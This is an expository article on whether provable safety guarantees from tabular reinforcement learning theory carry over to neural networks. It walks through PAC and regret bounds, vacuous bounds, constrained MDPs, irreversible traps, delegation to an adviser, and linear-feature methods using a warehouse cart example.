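# Can provable safety guarantees from tabular learning theory reach large neural networks?

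## What does a provable safety guarantee say, and when does it say nothing?

A provable safety guarantee for a learning system is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, some measure of error or harm stays below a definite number. Such theorems come from learning theory, the part of mathematics and computer science that studies how much a system can infer from limited data. Unlike a test result, a theorem also covers cases nobody has tried, provided its assumptions hold there. The strongest results concern agents that learn by trial and error in worlds small enough that every possible situation can be listed. For large neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters), the classical theorems tend to give limits so large that they rule nothing out.

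### States, tables and functions

A cart carries parcels across a warehouse floor of 25 squares, one of which is beside an open stairwell. Its battery has four charge levels. A *state* describes everything that affects what happens next, here the cart's square and charge level, so there are 100 states. In each state, the cart can take four *actions*: north, south, east or west. The floor is slippery, so an action determines only the probabilities of the next state. After every move, the cart receives a *reward* between 0 and 1, which is higher when a parcel has moved closer to the loading bay. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state,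 and its *value* is the average total reward it earns in one *episode*, here a run of 20 moves.

With 100 states and four actions, the cart can keep a separate estimate for each of the 400 state-action pairs, which is called the *tabular* setting. The textbook chapter *Approximate Dynamic Programming* classifies methods that use such a look-up table as "exact" because they compute the optimal solution or converge to it. But each entry is learned separately, so slipping ten times on one square doesn't change the cart's estimates for the square next to it.

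If the cart has only a camera picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, instead of knowing its square and charge level, the number of possible pictures has about 24,000 digits. That is too many pictures to list in a table. The usual solution is *function approximation*, in which one parameterised function, such as a neural network, maps any picture to an action or an estimate of value. Changing the weights after one picture also changes the output for other pictures. This lets the cart handle pictures it has never seen, but it also makes its behaviour on them hard to predict.

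Either way the cart starts out ignorant and loses reward while it learns. *Regret* measures the loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it over K episodes as

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\right),$$

where V* is the value of the best possible policy and the other term is the value of the policy that the learner follows in episode k, both measured from that episode's starting state.

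### The parts of a guarantee

Any theorem about the cart bounds a particular quantity, which might be regret, the probability of entering the stairwell square during an episode, or the share of states in which the policy disagrees with an expert driver. A tight bound on one of these may not limit the others. For example, if the reward function doesn't account for the stairwell, a cart with zero regret may still run along the stairwell's edge twenty times a day.

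The theorem also specifies a source of randomness, usually the draw of the training examples, the cart's random slips on the floor, or the learner's own random choices. Its probabilities refer only to that source. Most theorems allow a failure probability, written δ, and 1 − δ is the *confidence level*. At δ = 0.05, the whole procedure of collecting data, learning and computing the bound has at most a 5% chance of producing a false bound. The 95% confidence level applies to this procedure, not to how often the cart behaves well. When the bound is false, the theorem guarantees nothing about the cart's behavior.

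A guarantee also depends on assumptions that cannot be eliminated. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a no-free-lunch theorem about any learner that sorts inputs into two classes and sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a task on which a perfect rule exists but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, is wrong on at least an eighth of cases. This is because the labels on inputs it has seen do not constrain the labels on the rest unless we assume a connection. Theorems about the cart typically assume that the Markov condition holds, or that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the situations the cart will meet later.

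A rigorously proved bound may still be too loose to be useful. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a bound can be valid and still numerically loose. For each theory he covers, he tracks the object it controls, the assumptions it needs and the phenomena it doesn't cover. Those omissions matter for safety because a theorem about one kind of disturbance does not carry over to another.

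### Averages, the course of learning, and every input

Some guarantees concern average behaviour once learning is over. In reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), the common form is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a stated number of episodes, the learner produces a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that PAC is better suited than regret to settings where mistakes are serious, and gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. But a PAC guarantee of this form covers only the finished policy, so the trial also needs a bound on what happens during learning.

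Regret covers the whole course of learning, but only as a sum. A regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes could mean that the cart lost a hundredth of a point every time, or that it did perfectly except in five episodes where it lost everything. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of drug treatment, where rare severe complications and frequent mild side effects can add up to the same regret. Safety work often uses a constrained MDP, which sets a budget for a summed cost, and the same objection applies to that sum.

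Dann and his co-authors also prove a limit that holds even in the simplest learning problem, a repeated choice between two actions with unknown success rates. No algorithm can, on every such problem, both keep its expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds and make only finitely many mistakes larger than some small ε. Suppose a learner tries the worse-looking action a finite number of times and then drops it. If the success rates were slightly different, that action would be the better one, but the learner might see the same discouraging results, drop it, and lose a fixed amount in every round from then on. To avoid this, it must keep trying both actions forever, though more and more rarely, and for the cart one of those actions may be the move into the stairwell.

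Dann and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by accepting a fixed failure probability. Their *Uniform-PAC* criterion requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a loss above ε stays within a fixed limit for every ε at once. A learner that meets it converges to the best policy with that probability and also has low regret. But the criterion limits the number of mistakes without preventing early ones, and the first mistake may already cause irreversible harm.

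A claim about every input, such as "In no state does the policy steer into the stairwell," needs no distribution or confidence level. For the tabular cart, anyone can check this claim by reading the table entries for the squares near the stairwell. The cart could still slip in, since the floor is slippery, but the policy would not have steered it there. For the cart with the camera, nobody can check the policy this way, and average performance is a poor substitute. A policy that errs in under 1% of situations could err in every situation at the stairwell if the cart is seldom there.

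### The simplest error bound

The basic theorem about average error is short enough to prove here. Suppose an expert driver has marked the right move in m situations that come independently from one source, and a program searches for a rule that agrees with the driver. The *training error* is the share of those m examples on which the rule disagrees. The *true error* is the probability that it disagrees on a fresh situation from the same source. Let H be the set of all rules that the program could possibly return, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and let |H| be the number of rules in it. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

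$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof in two steps. The first step applies to a single rule chosen before the data arrive. Its training error is an average of m independent results, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard fact about averages, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). With 10,000 examples, the probability of an excess of 0.02 or more is at most about 1 in 3,000.

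That step does not apply to the rule the program returns, because the program chose that rule for its good results on these same examples. A person who tosses a fair coin ten times gets ten heads with probability 1/1024. If a thousand people do this, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 62%, even though every coin is fair. Similarly, when a program searches through many rules and reports the best one, that rule may have done well on the examples by chance.

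The remedy is the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. (For the thousand people, it gives an upper bound of 1000/1024, or 98%, which is somewhat too high.) If each rule in H is allowed a failure probability of δ/|H|, these probabilities sum to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no rule in H fails, including the one the program returns. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to δ/|H| and solving for t gives the square root above. The bound depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so doubling that number adds only 0.69 to ln|H|. Lotfi and colleagues prove a more general version, in which some rules receive a larger share of δ than others, with the shares chosen beforehand. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds use such unequal shares.

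Suppose the rules are the cart's own tables, each of which assigns one of 4 moves to each of 100 states. There are 4¹⁰⁰ of them, a number with 61 digits, but its natural logarithm is only 138.6. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 138.6 + 3.0, the denominator is 20,000, and the square root is about 0.08. If the chosen table disagrees with the driver on 2% of the recorded examples, then with 95% confidence it will disagree on at most about 10% of new ones. Lowering δ, the allowed chance that the bound fails, from one in twenty to one in a million raises the gap only from 0.084 to 0.087.

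The theorem can be applied to neural networks, even though real-valued weights would make the class infinite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the class is finite. The class of networks with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 16 million members, and the logarithm of that number is about 11.1 million. With 60,000 examples and the same δ, the gap is about 9.6.

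### Vacuous bounds

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that it is below 9.6 adds no information. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) illustrates the term with a guarantee that a classifier of handwritten digits will err less than 500% of the time. The threshold for a vacuous bound can reasonably be lower than 1. If only one of the cart's four moves is right, picking at random gives an error rate of 0.75, so a bound of 0.8 is not worth much either. Lotfi and colleagues also use random guessing as their threshold.

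A vacuous bound is still true, and it is not evidence that the network performs badly. In principle, more data would shrink the gap. For the million-weight network, it falls to 1 at around 5.5 million examples and to 0.1 at around 555 million. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, does a similar calculation for a 100-megabyte image network, which she describes as relatively small by present standards. Showing that training comes within 20 percentage points of the best network in the class, with just 50% confidence, takes about 28 billion examples.

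She blames the union bound for part of this. It treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight as separate chances to fail, even though their errors are almost the same. The classical refinement replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This doesn't solve the problem, because the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous. They also cite experiments in which deep networks fitted randomly shuffled training labels with almost no training error. A network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing about new cases, so the class contains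 rules with a very large gap, and any single bound that covers every rule in the class must be at least that large.

Regret bounds are also vacuous when the number of episodes, K, is too small. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and L the number of moves in an episode. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case regret in the tabular setting, ignoring constants and logarithms, is the smaller of √(SAL³K) and LK. The bound LK is trivial, because even a learner that earned nothing would lose at most L per episode. The other bound is smaller only when K exceeds SAL. For the tabular cart, the theorem rules nothing out until after 8,000 episodes, and it guarantees an average loss of at most a tenth of the maximum only after some 800,000. If camera pictures replace the 100 states, the threshold has 24,000 digits.

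Theorists therefore look for a measure to replace the number of states. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), when parametric functions define the problem, regret bounds depend on the complexity of the function class. Steier lists several measures of this complexity and warns that the theorems that use them need structural assumptions that an arbitrary deep network may well violate.

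Since 2017, researchers have found ways to bring bounds on prediction error below 1 for some deep networks, but these methods change what the bound is about. Theorems that keep a learning agent within a safety limit also rely on finite lists and on confidence statements that must hold for every item on them. When a network replaces the table, do these proofs fail at the same point as the proofs about prediction error, and do the same remedies work?

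## What can be proved when every situation fits in a table?

In the tabular setting, a learner can respect a safety limit from its first episode onwards if it is given one safe policy to start from. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, and also bounded how much reward the learner loses by being cautious.

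Their theorem concerns a *constrained MDP*, in which every action in every state has a cost between 0 and 1 as well as a reward. For the warehouse cart, a move into the stairwell square could cost 1 and every other move 0. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le B,$$

where the two values are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of an episode, and B is the budget. The *constraint violation* of a policy is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds B.

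The budget limits an average, so with B = 0.10 the cart may fall down the stairs in one episode out of ten, or about 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes, with zero constraint violation. An operator who wants fewer falls can choose a smaller budget, but not exactly 0, because the method needs a *safe baseline policy* whose fall rate is known in advance to be strictly below B. The difference leaves room for the extra falls that the learner's experiments may cause.

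### Paying for an experiment

The idea already works when an episode consists of a single decision. Say the budget is 0.10, the baseline action costs 0.05 on average, and there is a second action that nobody has tried. For all the learner knows, the new action costs 1 every time. It can still choose that action at random in a share p of episodes, as long as the expected cost of each episode stays within budget even in the worst case:

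$$0.05\,(1-p)+1\cdot p\;\le\;0.10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\;\le\;\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 5.3\%.$$

Each trial then provides evidence about the real cost. Suppose that cost is 0.08 and the observed average matches it. After n trials, the learner can be 95% confident, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the cost is at most 0.08 + √(ln 20 / (2n)). The learner replaces the 1 with this bound and recalculates p.

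| Trials of the new action | Upper limit on its cost | Permitted share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.32 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 73% |
| about 3,700 | 0.10 | 100% |

The last row comes from setting the square root equal to 0.02, the difference between the real cost and the budget. Because the permitted share rises as trials accumulate, the learner collects those 3,700 trials in roughly 5,200 episodes. At a constant 5.3% it would need about 71,000. For an action with a real cost of 0.30, the share would level off at 20%, because randomly choosing the new action one time in five gives an expected cost of exactly 0.10. The best policy in a constrained MDP is often a random mixture of this kind.

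The example is too optimistic because its 95% confidence applies to a single look at the data, but this learner looks again after every trial, and each look is another chance to be misled. If the union bound covers 10,000 looks, the number of trials needed rises from about 3,700 to about 15,300.

### The same idea for a whole table

In a full MDP, the cost of a policy depends on the cost of each action and on where the action leads, and the learner knows neither. Liu and colleagues' algorithm first counts the number of times N that the learner has taken each action in each state at each position in the episode. The cart has 100 states, four actions and 20 moves, so it needs 8,000 counters. The algorithm then averages over these visits to estimate the rewards, the costs and the probabilities of each next state.

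Around every estimate the learner places an interval of half-width

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16\,S^{2}A\,L\,K}{\delta},$$

with N set to 1 where there have been no visits. S, A, L and K are the numbers of states, actions, moves per episode and episodes, as before. The logarithm comes from the union bound over all the entries and all the episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value throughout the run.

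The learner then makes its cost estimates pessimistic by adding (1 + SL)β to each one. The 1 allows for error in the cost itself, and the SL allows for error in the S next-state probabilities, since each may be wrong by up to β and landing in a different state can change the remaining cost by up to L. If all the intervals are correct, no policy's true cost exceeds its cost under these raised estimates.

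Early on, the raised cost estimates make every policy look dangerous, including the baseline. The learner repeats the baseline as long as its estimated cost is at or above the midpoint between its known true cost, B₀, and the budget, B. After that, the learner runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose raised cost is at most B. It can find this policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

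The learner is safe because in every episode it runs either the baseline, which is safe by assumption, or a policy whose raised cost, and therefore true cost, is within budget. This proof depends on a single event, that all the intervals are correct, so δ is the probability of any violation in the entire run, not a separate risk in each episode.

Pessimism alone could leave the cart on a mediocre route forever, so the learner is optimistic about reward. It adds a bonus proportional to β to each estimated reward, which makes rarely tried actions more attractive. The bonus must be larger than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the best policy may at first look unsafe and be ruled out. A mixture of that policy and the baseline is still allowed, and Liu and colleagues choose a bonus large enough to make up for the reward lost by mixing. The chosen policy's estimated reward, including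 the bonus, is then always at least as high as the best policy's true reward.

It follows that the learner loses reward only to the extent that its estimates are too high, and they can be too high only by a multiple of the interval widths at the places it visits. Each visit narrows an interval. Because 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, the widths add up to something that grows like a square root. For large K, the regret is at most of order

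$$\frac{L^{3}}{B-B_0}\sqrt{S^{3}A\,K},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as 1/√K, with no violation in any episode. Earlier algorithms achieved regret of order √K only by letting the total violation grow like √K too.

The division by B − B₀ arises because a baseline that barely meets the budget leaves little room for exploration. In the one-step example, a baseline with a cost of 0.09 instead of 0.05 would have allowed the untried action in only 1.1% of episodes at the start.

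### How long the cart would have to wait

The theorem's two guarantees differ greatly in practical value. In the cart example, the budget is 0.10 and the baseline costs 0.05. The pessimistic correction adds 2,001 times β to every estimated cost, over 20 moves, and the cart may depart from its baseline only once the total correction falls below about 0.025. By the formulas above, this takes more than a hundred trillion episodes. Until then, the safety guarantee holds, but the cart only repeats the route it was given, and the regret guarantee is vacuous.

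So an overly loose estimate makes this kind of learner useless instead of dangerous, which is the right way round for safety. It also explains why theorists put so much effort into improving the regret bound of a method that is already safe. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, keep the guarantee of no violation in any episode, again with a known baseline, and lower the regret to order

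$$\frac{L^{2.5}}{B-B_0}\,S\sqrt{A\,K}.$$

Bura and colleagues removed a factor of √S in 2022, and the new algorithm, DOPE+, removes a further factor of √L. Its predecessor assumed that a mistaken transition could change the remaining cost by the maximum, L, at every step. Yu and colleagues instead use the variance of the remaining cost. These variances sum to at most about L² over an episode, so a typical step contributes √L rather than L, and the correction can be smaller without giving up safety.

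For the cart, the two improvements together reduce the leading term by a factor of 45. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that term becomes informative after about 130 billion episodes instead of 256 trillion. That is still far too many for a warehouse, but the dependence on L can't be improved much further. The limit of order L^1.5 √(SAK) that Zhang and colleagues proved for learning without constraints applies here too. When the margin B − B₀ is a fixed fraction of L, DOPE+ is within a factor of √S, or 10 for the cart, of this limit. Since the limit comes from the unconstrained problem, it doesn't show whether a thin margin must increase the number of episodes needed as much as it does in the current bounds.

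### When nobody knows a safe policy

Yu and colleagues defend the assumption of a known baseline by arguing that a learner starts with no information about its surroundings and would find it hard to satisfy the constraint at that point. Liu and colleagues also examine what is possible without a known baseline, when the learner knows only that some policy of cost B₀ exists.

In each episode, the second algorithm runs the policy with the highest estimated reward minus a weight times the estimated cost. The weight rises when the estimated cost plus a safety margin exceeds the budget, and falls otherwise. The margin shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the episode number, which is slow enough that the sum of the margins cancels the part of the violation that would otherwise keep growing. With high probability, the total violation then stays below a constant however long the run lasts, and regret over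 K episodes is still of order √K.

That guarantee is weak. The constant is of order L⁵S³A/(B − B₀)², which for the cart is large enough to permit the greatest possible violation in each of the first 250 trillion episodes. The violations occur early, while the algorithm is still exploring. The total is also a plain sum, so an episode below budget cancels one above it. Yu and colleagues object to such sums because a learner can alternate between safe and unsafe policies and still end with a total of zero. They count only the positive violations and require each to be zero.

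The terminology in this literature needs care for the same reason. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) studies a tabular learner that runs without episodes, and notes that "zero" in such results can still include a fixed amount of violation during the initial learning period. The average violation from that period approaches zero over a long enough run, but anyone near the machine early on is still exposed to it.

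### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In proving their guarantees, Liu, Yu and their colleagues assume that each episode starts afresh. If the cart falls down the stairs and breaks in episode 5, episode 6 still begins with a working cart. Agarwal and colleagues do without fresh starts, but they assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other. Neither assumption holds where damage is permanent. Suppose the untried action in the one-step example destroys the cart for good. A learner that chooses it with probability 5.3% each round has a more than 99% chance of destroying the cart within 100 rounds.

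*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which before acting.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the impossibility precise with two small worlds. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, while action *b* leads to a trap, a state with no exit where the reward is always 0. The second world is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. Suppose a learner chooses *a* on its first move with probability p. It falls into the trap on that move with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and in that world the learner's expected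 loss is at least half of all the reward available from then on. More computing power or patience would not help, because the learner can only tell the worlds apart by taking an action that may lead to the trap.

Regret theory usually avoids this problem in one of two ways. Some theorems, like that of Agarwal and colleagues, assume that the learner can always recover from a mistake. Others judge the learner's later choices relative to the situation its earlier mistakes have put it in. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by the second standard, a learner that has gone to Hell counts as a success, because all actions there are equally bad and its choices can't lose it anything more. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to have low regret in this sense across a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they are designed to keep exploring.

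The two-worlds argument leaves one way out, which is to get the missing information from somebody else.

### Learning which actions an adviser would take

Kosoy's setting has no episodes or resets. A reward n steps in the future counts γⁿ times as much as one now, where γ is just below 1, so the learner's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. On each step, the learner can act itself or delegate to an adviser, who takes the action while the learner observes both the action and its result.

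The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one specifies all transition probabilities and how likely the adviser is to take each action in each state. Under every hypothesis and in every state, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best action with probability greater than some ε. The adviser need not be good at the task. If all actions are safe, an adviser who picks at random qualifies, though a learner that always delegated to it would do badly.

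At regular intervals, the learner draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and starts to follow the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the learner takes the action, which must be safe whichever of those hypotheses is correct, because the adviser never takes a fatal action. If the adviser would never take the action under even one of them, the learner delegates to the adviser. After each step, the learner updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses whose probability has dropped below a threshold η.

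This learner can enter a trap by its own action only if it has mistakenly ruled out the true hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, this happens with probability at most η(N − 1). The learner also needs less help over time. It delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so watching the adviser gives it information of at least order ηε on average. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε).

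With a suitable choice of η, total regret grows as the ¾ power of the horizon and the number of delegations as the ¼ power. When the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the learner makes only ten times as many requests for help, and the share of the available reward it loses falls to a tenth. The learner can outperform its adviser, who may only rarely choose a best action.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner request a *roll-out*, a record of what happens when a policy it specifies is run, without having to run the policy itself. In a large class of worlds with irreversible transitions, the paper's algorithm has regret of order √T after T steps, and the roll-outs it requests contain only about log T transitions in total. Going from a million steps to a billion increases log T by 50%. But someone or something must carry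 out the roll-outs, and must either be able to do so without suffering the harm the learner is trying to avoid or be willing to suffer it.

Both methods depend on a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues, whose own method uses a mentor in infinite state spaces, describe the two earlier regret bounds as linear in the number of states. For the cart with the camera, the number of states has 24,000 digits. Kosoy's theorem, however, is stated in terms of N, the number of hypotheses, and Kosoy leaves a version in terms of states and actions to future work.

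The difference matters because a list of every hypothesis the learner can't rule out is often enormous. Suppose the cart knows everything about the floor except which of its 400 state-action pairs are slippery. Then there are N = 2⁴⁰⁰ hypotheses, and the regret bound, which contains a factor of N^1.5, becomes informative only when the horizon exceeds 10⁷⁰⁰ steps. The method is efficient when the learner already knows nearly everything and has only a few hypotheses left to choose between.

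### What the proofs take from the table

The confidence intervals in constrained MDPs shrink only when the learner returns to a state it has already counted. If a cart steers by camera, the camera may never record the same image twice. Every count then stays at 0 or 1, β never falls, and the cart repeats its baseline forever. Kosoy's algorithm keeps no visit counts, but its beliefs can settle only because each hypothesis is a complete table of transition probabilities. It also has to check every remaining hypothesis before it acts. Roll-outs make gathering information less dangerous, but the proof for them still assumes a world with finitely many states.

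In each case, the proof assumes a safe starting point, so someone must already know the baseline policy or supply the adviser or the roll-outs. A baseline is the easiest of these to test. If its average safety cost is 0.05 per episode, and no single episode can have a cost above 1, about 600 trial runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is within a budget of 0.10, although nothing guarantees safety during those runs. No similar test can establish that an adviser never takes a fatal action in any state. Those states include ones that people have never experienced and that arise only because of what the learner has done, and an adviser's good record in familiar situations is weak evidence that it will be safe there.

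The proofs for constrained MDPs also assume that each entry in the cost table measures the harm somebody wants to prevent, although the learner has to discover the values. If parking in front of the fire door has a cost of 0, the cart can block the door in every episode without violating the constraint.

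## What is lost when a function replaces the table?

In the tabular proofs, the learner's uncertainty depends on visit counts. A cart that steers by camera never builds up these counts, so it needs another way to estimate its uncertainty about a state it has never visited.

### Counting directions instead of visits

The simplest substitute for a table is a linear model. A designer describes every state-action pair by d numbers, called its *features*. The model assumes that the expected cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Suppose the cart's features are its speed and its load, each scaled from 0 to 1. The learner then has to learn only two weights, no matter how many different pictures the camera can take.

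The learner's uncertainty about a move with feature vector φ is

$$u(\phi)=\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top},$$

where the φᵢ are the feature vectors of the moves made so far. Before there are any data, Λ is the identity matrix I, and u is the ordinary length of the vector. Each move then enlarges Λ in its own direction, so u becomes small in directions the learner has often tried and stays large in the others.

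Suppose the cart has made 99 fast moves without a load, (1, 0), and 24 very slow moves with a full load, (0, 1). Λ then has 100 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Move | Features | Times tried | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, empty | (1, 0) | 99 | 0.10 |
| Crawling, full load | (0, 1) | 24 | 0.20 |
| Fairly fast, empty | (0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.06 |
| Fairly fast, heavy load | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.17 |

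The cart has never made the last two moves, but the model treats them as combinations of moves the cart has made. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, and u is then 1/√(N + 1).

To get a confidence interval, the learner multiplies u by a factor that grows with the number of features. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 + √(d ln(4K/δ)) for problems with a single decision per round, if the noise and the weights have size at most 1. For two features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 6.2. An interval of ±0.05 then takes about 15,000 moves in one direction, but those moves count toward the interval for every state whose features point the same way.

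All this depends on the cost being a weighted sum. Suppose the cart tips over only when it is both fast and heavily loaded. Fast empty moves and slow loaded moves cost 0, so the learner estimates both weights as 0. After a million moves of each kind, u for the fast, heavy move is 0.001. The learner is then confident that this move is harmless, even though it has never made it and a table would still show zero visits.

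A function class that doesn't contain the true function can produce intervals that are too narrow. The learner can then leave the baseline for a policy that exceeds the budget, which is a worse failure than the tabular learner's excessive caution.

Steier proposes checking the linear assumption by fitting value estimates to data from a random policy, then measuring their errors on fresh data. Errors that grow with the length of the episode suggest a bad fit. But the check requires running a random policy, and it covers only the situations that policy reaches.

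### Zero violations with linear features

For whole episodes, the transitions must be linear too. In a *linear MDP*, the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s is the dot product φ(s, a)·μ(s′), where φ(s, a) is a known list of d features and μ(s′) is an unknown list of d numbers. If the features are positive and sum to 1, every move draws the next state from a mixture of the same d probability distributions, with the features as the weights.

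Kitamura and colleagues proved that a learner in a constrained linear MDP can stay within its budget in every episode. They assume that the features are known and exactly right, that rewards and costs are known linear functions of them (a simplification they say is easy to remove), and that the learner has a safe baseline policy with a known margin B − B₀. As in the tabular algorithms, the learner is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, but it uses u in place of the visit count.

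Finding a policy that satisfies the pessimistic budget was difficult because linear programming needs a variable for every state. Kitamura and colleagues instead score each action by its optimistic reward plus a weight λ times its pessimistic safety, and the learner chooses actions at random, favouring higher scores. A larger λ makes safety count for more. The learner searches by repeated halving for a small λ that keeps the policy's pessimistic cost within budget. If even the largest allowed λ fails, it runs the baseline for that episode.

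With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's policy exceeds the budget, and the number of episodes in which the learner must fall back on the baseline is at most of order

$$\frac{d^{3}L^{4}}{(B-B_0)^{2}}\,\ln\frac{KL}{\delta}.$$

Because of the logarithm, going from a million episodes to a billion raises this limit by only about a third. The learner needs the baseline only while its estimates are still uncertain in the places the baseline visits. Each baseline run adds data in the uncertain directions, and a d-dimensional space has a limited supply of them. Regret is at most of order √(d⁵L⁸K)/(B − B₀), plus a term that hardly grows with K. An earlier algorithm for the same setting let the total violation grow like √K and needed computation of order K to the power L.

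Neither the regret nor the computing time depends on the number of states. With two features, 20 moves and the margin of 0.05 used before, the main regret term becomes informative after about 820 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding figure for the best tabular method on the 100-state floor was 130 billion, so the linear method is slower there. But its figure would still be 820 billion for a camera whose number of possible pictures has 24,000 digits.

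Two features are unlikely to be enough, however, because every move on the floor would then have to be a mix of the same two destination patterns. The small floor alone can have up to 100 independent patterns, one for each state, and with d = 100 the figure rises to about 3 × 10²⁰ episodes. The theorem replaces the number of states with the number of features, which helps only if someone can find a short list of features that describes the world exactly.

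A learner could try to find the list on its own. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) let it search a class of candidate feature maps, one of which must be exactly right. They proved that regret and total constraint violation grow at most on the order of K^¾. This result doesn't provide a guarantee for every episode, and the violation is again a plain sum, so episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can cancel out violations in others.

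It also leaves out most of what the learner does. For each policy it deploys, the algorithm makes 2L extra runs, in which it follows the previous policy up to some point and then takes a completely random action. With 20 moves per episode, 40 out of every 41 runs don't count towards the violation, and any of those random actions could lead into the stairwell. In their experiments, the researchers replaced the feature search with a neural method that, as they point out, the theorem doesn't cover.

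### Good features can leave an exponential search

Linear transitions are a strong assumption. A weaker one is that the features are good enough to predict how much reward will follow a move (its value). Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this weaker assumption does not make reinforcement learning efficient, although it would make ordinary prediction from a fixed source of data efficient.

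The construction hides one reward in a large tree. With two choices at each of 20 forks, there are about a million endpoints, and only one has a reward. Without further information, the learner can only try endpoints one after another. Features usually let a learner use an observation at one endpoint to learn about others with similar features, but they help little when the endpoints' feature vectors are almost at right angles to each other. High-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of such vectors. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result in geometry, a space of 4,000 dimensions contains a million unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are all at most 1/6 in absolute value, and a space of 8,000 dimensions contains a trillion.

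Each endpoint now gets one of these vectors as its features. Wherever the reward is, using the features of the rewarded endpoint as weights gives a good linear predictor, which outputs 1 there and nearly 0 everywhere else. But finding no reward at one endpoint rules out only that endpoint, because the small permitted errors are enough to hide the reward at any of the others. Du and colleagues proved that with errors of order √(L/d), the learner still needs a number of episodes exponential in L, even if the features approximate the values of all policies, transitions are deterministic and the learner knows them in advance. Since neural networks can represent linear functions, the result also applies to them.

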